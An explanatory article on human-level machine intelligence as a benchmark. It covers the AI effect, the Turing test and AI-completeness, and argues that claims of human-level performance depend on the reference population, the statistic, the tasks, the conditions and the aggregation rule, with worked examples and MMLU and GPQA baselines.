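# Human-level machine intelligence as a benchmark, and the problem of which humans to compare with

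## What it means to measure machines against human-level intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence is machine performance that matches human performance across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Researchers, forecasters and companies use it as a benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI). For decades, people treated particular tasks, especially chess, as signs of intelligence, but stopped doing so once a machine could perform them. Human ability seemed a more stable benchmark because a machine's success at a task doesn't change how well people perform it.

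The field of artificial intelligence had no definition of intelligence of its own. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, rests on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks found no description in it of what human intelligence is. In their 2006 technical report *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter still called it a fundamental problem that "nobody really knows what intelligence is".

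### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael made the earliest known statement of the idea in 1970, when he described AI as a collective name for problems that nobody could yet solve properly by computer.

Chess is the best-known case. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics complained that it had used brute force rather than real intelligence. People had already discounted memory and arithmetic in the same way, with less controversy. Some intelligence tests include memory and calculation tasks, which people once considered defining hallmarks of human intelligence. By 2006 Legg and Hutter could describe these tasks as trivial for a machine and therefore useless as a test of its intelligence. The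 tasks still work in tests for people, because someone who can remember a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks too. A pocket calculator can only handle the digits, so in this case it is reasonable to drop the task for machines and keep it for people.

Second Thoughts' blog post *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes the usual sequence for tests of machine intelligence. Someone proposes a test that no mechanical method seems able to pass, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Because people can see how the program works, they conclude that the test never required intelligence. The cycle then repeats, with complaints about moving goalposts (changing the standard for success after someone has met it or is about to). The weak step is concluding that something is not intelligent because we understand how it works. If that reasoning were sound, a complete account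 of the brain would show that people are not intelligent either.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggests that people discount what machines achieve because they are subconsciously trying to keep a special role in the universe for themselves. That motive does not explain every case. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, used to complain of this "AI effect", saying that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Yet Deep Blue disappointed him too, because it relied on brute force without any deep understanding of chess, and he did not think it a good example of the effect. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, likewise argue that complex but specific tasks, such as chess or the quiz show Jeopardy!, impress the public but are poor measures of machine intelligence.

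When a critic stops counting a task as evidence of human-level intelligence after a machine has done it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the critic has learned something about the task or is refusing to concede. If nobody could revise the standard afterward, the critic would not get to decide whether the task still counts.

Part of the AI effect concerns only labels. Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, observed that useful discoveries in AI quickly became specialties with their own names, and that outsiders then wondered why AI itself made so little progress. This relabeling hurts the reputation of AI research, but it does not change anyone's idea of what intelligence is, and a human benchmark would not prevent it.

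### Turing's imitation game

People were comparing machines with humans before the field of artificial intelligence had its name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game, which may owe something to a Victorian parlour game. In that game, a judge exchanges written notes with a man and a woman and has to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. According to the reconstruction in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020), Turing's version replaces the man with a computer, which pretends to be a woman over a text link. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often with the computer as with the man.

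To succeed, the computer had to fool judges as often as men did. Researchers now call the men's rate a human baseline, which is the score a particular sample of people got on a test, against which a machine is compared.

Later readers simplified the game. In what Hernández-Orallo calls the standard Turing test, a computer pretends to be a human, the second player is a human, and gender no longer matters. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell the two apart. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes this test as the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. Turing had specified little about the people in the comparison besides their gender, and the simplification removed that too. The human player and the judge may now be anyone. The judge's skill matters a good deal, because a machine may pass only because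 the judge is bad at telling the players apart.

Turing may not have intended to propose a measure of intelligence. In his paper, he set out to answer nine arguments against the idea of intelligent machines, and the word "test" took hold only after later interviews and decades of commentary. Hernández-Orallo thinks the field should have abandoned the test long ago because it measures likeness to humans instead of intelligence, and because open-ended conversation makes its results unreliable.

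*Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, defended Turing's imitation game on the ground that computers kept failing it. Turing had predicted that they would succeed, and the paper argued that the failure of his prediction showed the game was not too easy and was an apt test of human-level intelligence. This defence holds only while computers keep failing. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have since started to pass versions of the test, and Second Thoughts records the response that they were merely parroting.

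### Mueller in 1987, and AI-complete problems

One account of the AI effect traces the human standard to 1987, crediting someone named Mueller with proposing to compare AI with human intelligence and with the phrase "human-level machine intelligence". The likely source is Erik T. Mueller's doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*, but this has not been confirmed from its text. In the passage that people quote from it, Mueller wrote that daydreaming is "but one more AI-complete problem", and that solving any one problem of AI would bring solutions to all the others. The passage describes how AI problems relate to one another, but it does not propose a way to measure machines or mention any group of people.

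Mueller studied daydreaming. Two years earlier, in *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, Mueller and Dyer (1985) had presented DAYDREAMER, a program that generates imagined scenarios by drawing on a changing memory of past experiences. They held that daydreams help people to rehearse plans, learn from failures, be creative and regulate their emotions. A program that did all of this as people do would need much of what people know about everyday life, which is probably why Mueller counted daydreaming among the hardest problems.

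The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. People informally call a problem AI-complete if they believe it is as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence.

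The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, in a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, makes the link with people explicit. Solving such a problem presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence", and the examples are a system that can see as well as a human and a system that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has tried to state the idea formally. In his version, as the Alignment Forum's entry *AI-complete* reports it, a problem C has to meet two conditions:

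- A human oracle can solve C. (An oracle, in this theory, is a black box that returns answers.)
- Some polynomial-time algorithm, which roughly means a fast one, can convert any AI problem into C.

The second condition is hard to check because converting one problem into another requires an exact statement of both, and many problems in AI have no exact statement. Most people use the term only to mean "very difficult."

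The idea of AI-completeness did not end the dispute over moving goalposts, because critics can revise a list of AI-complete problems like any other list of tasks. If the idea had held up, success at one AI-complete task would have amounted to success at all of them. Researchers once considered machine translation AI-complete. Large language models can now translate, and one may conclude either that these models have general human-level intelligence or that translation was never AI-complete. The informal definition of AI-completeness does not settle which conclusion is right.

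The comparison with human level is older than Mueller's dissertation. It goes under several names, including "human-level artificial intelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence", and the earliest work Hernández-Orallo cites for it is by McCarthy, from 1983. The evidence supports only the claim that Mueller was among the early users of the term "AI-complete".

### The case for a human standard

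Whoever first put it forward, the argument that a human standard would hold the goalposts still goes roughly like this:

1. Any list of tasks that require intelligence rests on somebody's judgement about those tasks.
2. The judgement often leans on the fact that nobody yet knows a mechanical way to do the task. A working program supplies one, and the judgement falls.
3. Critics can therefore revise the list after every success, and no success on it settles anything.
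4. What people can do does not depend on what machines can do, or on anyone's opinion of machines. Human ability is a fixed standard outside the dispute.
5. People do a great many different things. A machine that matched them across the whole range could not owe its success to a trick that suits one task.
6. Everyone already grants that people are intelligent. A critic who accepts the match and still withholds the word needs a reason that would not disqualify people as well.

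The columnist Fred Reed made the last point on the machine's behalf in 2006, when he remarked that if he beat the world chess champion, others would think him very bright. This has some force as an argument for judging machines and people by the same standard. It is weaker when a machine matches people at a single game than when it matches them across the whole range of abilities, because onlookers assume that a person who plays chess that well can also read a newspaper and cook dinner, neither of which Deep Blue could do.

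Breadth therefore matters a great deal, but in practice researchers have often left it out. In *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid suspect that much work on programs that solve intelligence-test problems rests on an unspoken assumption that a program has human-level intelligence if and only if it can solve them. The history of arithmetic is evidence against that assumption.

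Comparing machines with humans has not kept the tests fixed either. Charts of AI progress commonly show human performance as a horizontal line. Hernández-Orallo describes how, when a system crosses that line, researchers tend to replace the benchmark with a harder one, a pattern known as "challenge-solve-and-replace". The image-recognition set CIFAR10 has a harder companion, CIFAR100. SQuAD1.1, a test of reading comprehension, gave way to SQuAD2.0, and the language test GLUE to SuperGLUE. Researchers often have a good reason for the change, because systems reach high scores through shortcuts, such as obscure statistical regularities in the data, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do sums but was reading its questioners' faces. But the standard then changes after a system has met it, which the comparison with people was supposed to prevent. To prevent it, researchers would have to fix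 the tasks as well as the human level.

### Human-level and human-like

Critics who accept that a machine matches human performance but still won't call it intelligent usually object to how it works. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. *Human-like* intelligence means thinking by processes comparable to ours, while *human-level* intelligence means thinking as well as humans do. Neither implies the other. A system may reach human level by means quite unlike ours, as Deep Blue did at chess, and a system with a human-like organisation may perform well below human level. DAYDREAMER counts as human-like, since Mueller and Dyer offered it as a theory of how people daydream.

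The distinction between level and process explains part of the disagreement over Deep Blue. Kasparov's defeat showed the level a machine had reached at one game. McCarthy was disappointed with the process, because the machine won without understanding chess in any depth. Some apparent changes of standard are shifts between these two questions, but a critic who cared about process from the beginning has not changed standards. Turing's game is harder to classify. Subasioglu and Subasioglu class it as a test of performance because it ignores the machine's inner workings, but it rewards performing like a human, so a computer that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal itself as a machine.

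Subasioglu and Subasioglu think the field should attend to process, and one of their arguments applies to any claim of human-level intelligence based on test scores. Nobody thinks a competent adult is unintelligent because she fails questions about a subject she has never studied. Similarly, a machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its training didn't cover the material, and it may pass because it has already seen the questions. A score therefore depends on both capacity and exposure, which they regard as a structural fault of measuring systems by what the systems can currently do. This is a good point, but human scores also depend on both capacity and schooling, which makes the choice of people to compare with matter more.

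Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow competence, and people usually define it by comparison with humans. Some definitions consider only the level of performance, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Some cognitive scientists would also require human-like processes.

### Which humans?

The claim that human ability is a fixed standard is incomplete, because people's abilities differ, at some tasks enormously, and the word "human" doesn't specify a particular person or group.

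Published definitions of human-level machine intelligence do not settle which humans to compare with. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine must be able to carry out human professions at least as well as a typical human. This standard is very demanding if "typical human" means a typical member of each profession, but it requires almost no skill in many professions if it means a typical adult, who cannot fly an airliner or take out an appendix. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, in which the machine matches humans in nearly every sphere of intellectual activity, has the same ambiguity. As Hernández-Orallo notes, Bostrom acknowledged that some people find the notion of a human level ill-defined.

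The online essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* uses the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia. In the study that introduced it, CheXNet outperformed three of four radiologists. Because fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, the model was better than 99 percent of humanity. If the four radiologists were representative of their profession, which is far from certain, it was also better than about three quarters of radiologists. Whether it had reached human level, passed it or fallen short depends on whether it is compared with the public, the average radiologist or the best one.

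In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) find that claims of human-level performance throughout AI evaluation depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. The sample often consists of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, so convenience determines the reference population, the group whose performance sets the standard. They would still keep the comparison with humans, because it helps to show which human tasks machines could take over and is something policy-makers and the public can understand. The online post *Taboo human-level intelligence* goes further and recommends avoiding the term, since human intelligence covers a wide spectrum and has more than one dimension.

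The choice of people can also shift under pressure, as a list of tasks can. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, saw it as a sign of progress that some people wanted to set the bar for AGI too high for most humans to pass. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of such claims, thought Legg was the one lowering the bar. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus replied that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, and that he wouldn't buy a calculator just because it was better at sums than a typical person, or even the most gifted one. Legg's complaint assumes that a machine should have to match most people. Marcus wants a machine to do the job properly, however badly people do it, so in his view the average person was never the right comparison.

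## What a claim of human-level performance leaves unspecified

Legg and Marcus disagreed about which people a machine should have to match. Had they agreed, "machine M is at human level" would still have been too vague to check, because the choice of people is only one of five things that the sentence leaves out:

- the reference population, such as all adults, graduates or specialists
- the statistic that stands for that population, such as its mean, its median, its 90th percentile or its best member
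- the tasks, and how much each of them counts
- the conditions of the test, including the time allowed, the tools, the pay that people received and the training that they or the machine had beforehand
- the rule for combining results on separate tasks into one verdict

For a single task, the claim fits on one line. Let P be the reference population, t the task and q the percentile that the machine has to reach. Then:

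M passes t if score(M, t) ≥ Q(q, P, t)

Here Q(q, P, t) is the q-th percentile of P on t, the score that q percent of the population fall below. If q is 50, the machine has to do at least as well as the median member of P. The mean or the best score can be used instead of the percentile. The conditions affect both sides of the inequality, since an extra hour or a calculator can raise the machine's score, the people's scores or both. When there are several tasks, an overall verdict also depends on the weights and the combining rule.

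### One score, three verdicts

Suppose a machine scores 70 on a test, and people's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) in each of three populations. Adults have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, graduates 60 and 12, and specialists 80 and 8. The machine's position in each population is the difference between 70 and the mean, divided by the standard deviation. It is 2 standard deviations above the mean for adults, 0.83 above for graduates and 1.25 below for specialists. A table of the normal distribution converts these distances into percentiles.

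| Reference population | Machine's percentile | Score needed to reach the median | Score needed to reach the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 98th | 40 | 59 |
| Graduates | 80th | 60 | 75 |
| Specialists | 11th | 80 | 90 |

The machine is better than nearly all adults, better than most graduates and worse than most specialists. It has reached human level for two of the three populations if the standard is the median, but only for adults in general if the standard is the 90th percentile. These numbers are invented, but CheXNet's standing similarly depended on whether it was compared with the public or the radiologists.

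Researchers who name a population choose very different ones. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal that Legg co-wrote, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They reason that real-world work draws on abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. Romero and colleagues regard the whole world population as the ideal reference, but point out that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. "Human level" may therefore be easier for a machine to reach when the comparison is with everyone alive than with a healthy, educated sample. Romero and colleagues also suggest that educated students may be well above the world average in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) but below it in customary knowledge,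 so choosing a more educated sample may not raise the standard for every ability.

Some claims have no reference population. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) finds that a surprising number of evaluations are presented as measuring human-like performance but use no human data.

The choice between mean and median matters most when scores are lopsided. The two are equal in a normal distribution, but on many specialist skills most people score close to zero. If nine people in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 100, the mean is 10 and the median is 0. A machine that scores 5 is then below the human mean but better than 90 percent of humans.

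Whether a machine is "better than the best human" depends on how many people the researchers tested. If they draw ten graduates from the population in the example, the top score will be about 78 on average, and if they draw a hundred, about 90. A machine that scored 85 would probably beat the best human in the smaller study and lose to the best in the larger one. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and they use the 99th percentile instead for their most demanding profile.

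### Tasks, weights and conditions

Test designers often set the weights unintentionally. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that covers many academic subjects, with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

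Whether a score weights questions or subjects equally can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of the law questions and 40 percent of the chemistry questions right, while another gets 80 percent in law and 90 percent in chemistry. If every question counts equally and law has far more questions, the first model can win by 82.7 percent to 81.5. If each subject counts equally, it loses by 65 to 85. If a human baseline fell between the two models' scores under both weightings, each model would beat it under one and fall short under the other.

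The answer key is another choice. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* reports an experiment in which people answered questions from common AI benchmarks and often disagreed with the single answer marked "correct". Agreement came close to being high only on a set of simple ethical questions, where it was 88 percent. If people often disagree with a benchmark's key, a machine with a perfect score matches the key better than people do and may not be answering as they would.

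People and machines normally take tests under different conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. Psychologists usually restrict access to tools when they test people, so that they know which ability they are measuring, while AI developers increasingly sell systems with tools built in. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because the model is hard to separate from the rest and users never use it alone. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when its developers put better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They also note that tools can spoil a measurement. If a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system can search the internet, the result measures its ability to search. At a minimum, they require that people in the baseline study get the same tools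 as the machine.

That requirement makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't specify the conditions. A historian with a search engine sets a different standard from a historian without one, though both are human. The time limit matters too, because a test without one would give the same score to a system that fixes a programming error in one minute and a system that takes six hours, even though the faster one is much more useful.

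Pay matters because people who have no reason to try hard will score below their ability, and a machine can then match their scores without matching their ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of chemical and biological knowledge, therefore calls for a short description of the incentives, such as hourly pay with a bonus for good performance. It also requires developers who call a baseline "expert" to state the participants' field and their education or experience. Developers should also disclose any recruitment method likely to bias the sample, give the uncertainty of the human score, and report important differences between the test given to people and the one given to the machine.

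### Passing every task

Human-level machine intelligence covers a broad range of tasks, so someone has to decide how to combine results from separate tasks. An obvious rule is that the machine must reach the human median on every task. Very few ordinary people would meet this standard, although it sounds as if it only requires the machine to be as good as an ordinary person.

Suppose ten abilities are independent, so that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Half of the population reaches the median on the first ability, half of those people also reach it on the second, and so on. The share that reaches the median on all ten is (1/2)^10, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

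Real abilities are not independent. As with memory for digits, strength in one tends to go with strength in others, and this raises the share. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, a paper in pure mathematics, give a formula for the chance that n normally distributed scores are all above their medians when every pair has the same correlation ρ:

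f(n, ρ) = E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))ⁿ]

Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is the probability that such a draw falls below z, and E means the average over all values of Z. If ρ is 0.5, the square root equals 1. Φ(Z) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of its n-th power is 1/(n+1), or 1 in 11 for ten abilities.

The same result follows, without the formula, from treating each ability as the sum of a general component, which is shared across all of a person's abilities, and a component specific to that ability, with both kinds varying equally between people. A person is above the median on all ten abilities only if their general component is greater than the largest of their ten specific shortfalls. The general component must therefore be the largest of eleven independent numbers from the same distribution, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

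Even with a substantial correlation between abilities, ten people out of eleven would fail a test that requires only median performance on every task. The share who pass shrinks as tasks are added, falling to 1 in 101 for a hundred abilities. A critic who refuses to call a machine human-level until it reaches the median on every task is setting a standard that most humans could not meet.

The US Air Force had a version of this problem with clothing and cockpits. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, checked how many of 4,063 flying personnel were approximately average in ten body dimensions that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average in a dimension if his measurement was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, roughly the middle 30 percent. Of the men, 1,055 were average in height, 302 of those were also average in chest circumference, and 143 of those were also average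 in sleeve length. The next six dimensions reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and no one was average in all ten.

The dimensions were correlated, as abilities are. If they had been independent, only about six men would have remained after the fifth measurement instead of 28. The correlation delayed the result but did not change it. Daniels was studying bodies, and his test was harder than reaching a median because a man could fail it by being too large as well as too small. His conclusion that a man who is average in everything is very rare still carries over to minds, because it depends on the number of dimensions and how weakly they are correlated.

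A machine can score above the median on every ability and still match far fewer than half of people on all of them at once. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would report a machine's percentile on each. They write that a system above the median on all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half is made up of different people each time. Suppose people's scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, and a machine is exactly at the median on all ten. One person in eleven would be worse than the machine at everything, and one in eleven would be better at everything. The other nine would be ahead of it in some faculties and behind it in others. To equal or beat half of the sample on all ten faculties at once, the machine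 would need to be at about the 86th percentile on each, or the 93rd if the faculties were independent.

### Averaging over tasks

The usual alternative is to average the scores, so that strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. This is reasonable up to a point, since people have uneven abilities too, but it can hide complete failures. If the human median is 60 on each of ten tasks, a machine that scores 90 on seven of them and 0 on the other three passes with an average of 63.

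Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much depends on this choice by applying several kinds of average to the same results. They all come from one formula, the generalized mean, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a very low score reduces the result more. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce further still. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the machine's score in its worst domain.

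Fourati took published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) in ten cognitive domains, where 100 percent is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 58 percent by the ordinary average, 16 percent by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. Fourati's own measure, which averages the generalized means for all exponents p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the ordinary average), gave it 24 percent. GPT-4 scored 27, 0, 0 and 7 percent on the same four measures. Both models are now old, but the results would vary as widely for any system with one very weak domain.

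GPT-5's very weak domain was storing long-term memories, where it scored zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. The 16 percent figure depends on that choice. If the floor had been one thousandth, GPT-5 would have scored about 32 percent with the same abilities. Fourati also argues that 24 percent is the more realistic figure because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored between about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests do not measure the same quantity.

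The criticism of the ordinary average is more convincing than the proposed replacement. A system that can't store a memory lacks something nearly every person has, and the 58 percent average doesn't show this. But judging a system by its lowest score alone would go too far in the other direction. Besold and colleagues note that Stephen Hawking would have scored poorly on some tests in a broad battery, and a rule that put him below human level would not fit what people mean by the phrase.

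### Whether the comparison means anything

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not define a mathematically meaningful property, partly because the human side of the comparison is ill-defined. People differ as individuals and in their culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is no standard mix of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities, and no fixed budget of time and resources. A claim that a system performs at human level therefore lacks a reference point. He calls the comparison sociological and says it cannot serve as the basis for a theoretical definition.

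The gaps he lists are real, but differences between people cannot by themselves make the comparison meaningless. Percentiles depend on those differences, and if every adult scored 40, there would be no 90th percentile. Psychologists have long given meaning to intelligence scores by norming, which locates a result in the distribution of a stated population. "Human-level" is incomplete in the same way as "taller than average", because neither names a population. "Taller than the median Dutch woman" is definite even though Dutch women vary in height.

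Majumdar's treatment of AGI supports this milder reading, that the claim is relative to stated choices but can still be true. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A claim that a system is an AGI is true or false once all four are specified. Without them, he says, it is "not false but undefined." A claim of human-level performance can be made definite in the same way if it also names a reference population and a statistic.

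An incomplete claim can be safe to make when the missing choices don't affect the answer. A pocket calculator outperforms humans at long division whichever humans we compare it with. In the example of the three populations, a machine that scores above 80 beats the median adult, graduate and specialist, and one that scores below 40 beats none of them. The choice of population matters only for scores between 40 and 80.

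Majumdar proves several theorems, of varying strength, about how far the verdict depends on the mix of tasks. He shows that a system can count as an AGI under one mix and not under another by making the whole test first a task that it does well and then a task that it does badly. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that two sensible mixes would give different verdicts. He also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can overturn the verdict, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition permits. If a system may fail on 5 percent of tasks and currently fails on none, it will still meet the breadth requirement after any change that affects less than 5 percent of the mix.

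He also shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. Anyone who wants a verdict that holds for every weighting must therefore judge the system by that score.

The differences between people undermine the idea that human performance is a standard independent of the dispute about machines. The median scores of adults and of specialists on a given test do not depend on anyone's opinion of machines, but no fact about people determines which of the two a machine should have to reach.

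### Humans are not fully general

Majumdar also argues that even if everyone agreed on a human baseline, matching it would not show general intelligence, because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. Yampolskiy (2020) had made a longer case for the same conclusion in *Human ≠ AGI*. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can is enough to show that humans are not general.

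His examples include programs that predict a person's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, and programs that extract passwords from the sound of typing. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that a surgeon cut them and fitted a device that permanently shuffled the signals. The brain would receive the same information in a scrambled order, but LeCun is confident that it would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because its wiring relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points.

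Yampolskiy's definition is strict enough to make his conclusion easy to reach. Under it, a chess grandmaster who could not learn to whistle would not count as general. No animal would either, and probably no machine ever will. He accepts that AGI in his sense is the same as superintelligence, but most people who use the term mean something weaker. His examples are also uneven. The evidence that people cannot read a retina is mainly that nobody has managed it, and he concedes that it is hard to know what humans cannot learn.

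Still, "human-level" and "general" are separate claims, and Yampolskiy is right that people often treat them as one. Under the formula for passing a task, any machine that guesses will pass a task that no human can do, because every percentile of every population does no better than guessing. Test designers leave such tasks out because they don't measure differences between people. A human benchmark therefore covers the tasks that people can do and care about, and a machine's success on it shows breadth only within that range.

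Yampolskiy's argument also adds humanity, considered as a single agent, as a candidate reference population. No single person can do everything that people can do between them, and only a tiny minority can do research in quantum physics. He thought that the AI programs of 2020, if combined into one system, would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. Outperforming humanity is a far harder standard to meet than any based on a percentile, because it compares the machine with the best human at every task.

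### Equal scores and equal ability

Suppose somebody has filled in all five parts, and the machine and the median graduate both score 60. Equal scores don't establish that the abilities behind them are equal, because the tests were made for people.

Besold and colleagues ask whether a test is *necessary* for intelligence, meaning that every intelligent system passes it, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that every system that passes it is intelligent. They conclude that there are serious doubts about both when the system is a machine. An intelligent system might fail because the instructions and format assume a human reader. That is one reason psychologists test animals with rewards instead of instructions. A system might also pass without being intelligent, because its programmers built it for the test. Practice improves people's scores only to a limited extent, but in 2003 Sanghi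 and Dowe described a program that could pass IQ tests, and such a program need not be able to do anything else.

Norming also makes IQ scores hard to interpret for machines. Psychologists scale the scores so that the population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a person who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the mean. Besold and colleagues ask what an IQ of 20 or 524 would mean for a machine. They also see no way to renorm the test for machines, because there is no normal population of machines and so no average machine.

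Sühr and colleagues state the problem more exactly with an idea from the theory of mental testing. A simple model of a test question is:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the question, ξ is the underlying ability, α sets how easy the question is, λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε is random error. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they are in. If α or λ differs between the groups, equal scores no longer imply equal abilities.

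For example, suppose that a person's score on a test is 10 plus 0.8 times their ability, while a machine's score is 50 plus 0.4 times its ability because many of the questions were in its training data. If both score 70, the person's ability is 75 and the machine's is 50. Psychologists routinely check for such differences in how scores relate to ability when they use a test in a new language or culture. Sühr and colleagues argue that AI researchers should do the same before they interpret a machine's score as they would a person's.

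Language models and humans can have similar average scores without sharing a trait. Personality questionnaires include items with reversed meanings, so that agreement raises the score on some and lowers it on others. A language model that gives the same answer to every question therefore scores near the middle of the scale, as the average human does. Sühr and colleagues think a researcher could easily mistake this for a human-like personality.

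They accept that benchmarks rank models well. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models kept their ranking although their accuracy changed. But a claim of human-level performance compares the machine's actual score with people's, so the ranking alone is not enough. In the earlier example, a fall from 70 to 60 on a rebuilt test would move the machine from the 80th percentile of graduates to the 50th, if the graduates' scores stayed the same.

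How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. A hospital that wants to know whether a program detects pneumonia as accurately as its radiologists can use the program's test score without a theory of its abilities, provided that the test X-rays resemble the hospital's own. If the hospital infers from the same score that the program can do the rest of a radiologist's job, it relies on a link between abilities that researchers have established in people but not in machines.

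## How measured results change with the people used for comparison

For several well-known AI benchmarks, researchers have published scores for more than one group of people, or more than one score for the same group. These scores show how much a judgment of a machine depends on the people it is compared with.

### Crowd workers, outsiders and experts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its questions from practice exams and other free sources online. The test covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Workers without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, got 34.5 percent right, while the estimate for experts was 89.8 percent.

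Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that second score rather than testing a group of experts. For exams with published results, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exams. For the others, they made an educated guess. The score therefore represents a person at the 95th percentile in law, medicine, physics and dozens of other subjects at once, who is probably even rarer than an airman of average build in every dimension.

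GPT-3, the largest language model tested, scored 43.9 percent, which was higher than the crowd workers' score but less than half the experts'. Correcting for guessing makes the contrast sharper. If people and models guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, the share of answers they know is (score − 25)/75, which is 13 percent for the crowd workers, 25 percent for GPT-3 and 86 percent for the experts. By the standard of untrained workers, a machine had therefore passed human level on MMLU in the paper that introduced the test. Because the paper compared models with experts, it concluded that the best ones needed substantial improvement in all 57 subjects.

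Models now score above 90 percent on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), an article in Nature by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. That is higher than both human figures, but a narrow lead over 89.8 percent means little because that number is partly a guess.

GPQA, a test from late 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has better human data because both experts and non-experts took it. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 percent. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent, although they had unrestricted access to the web and used it for more than half an hour on average. The best model at the time scored 39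 percent, above the non-experts and far below the experts.

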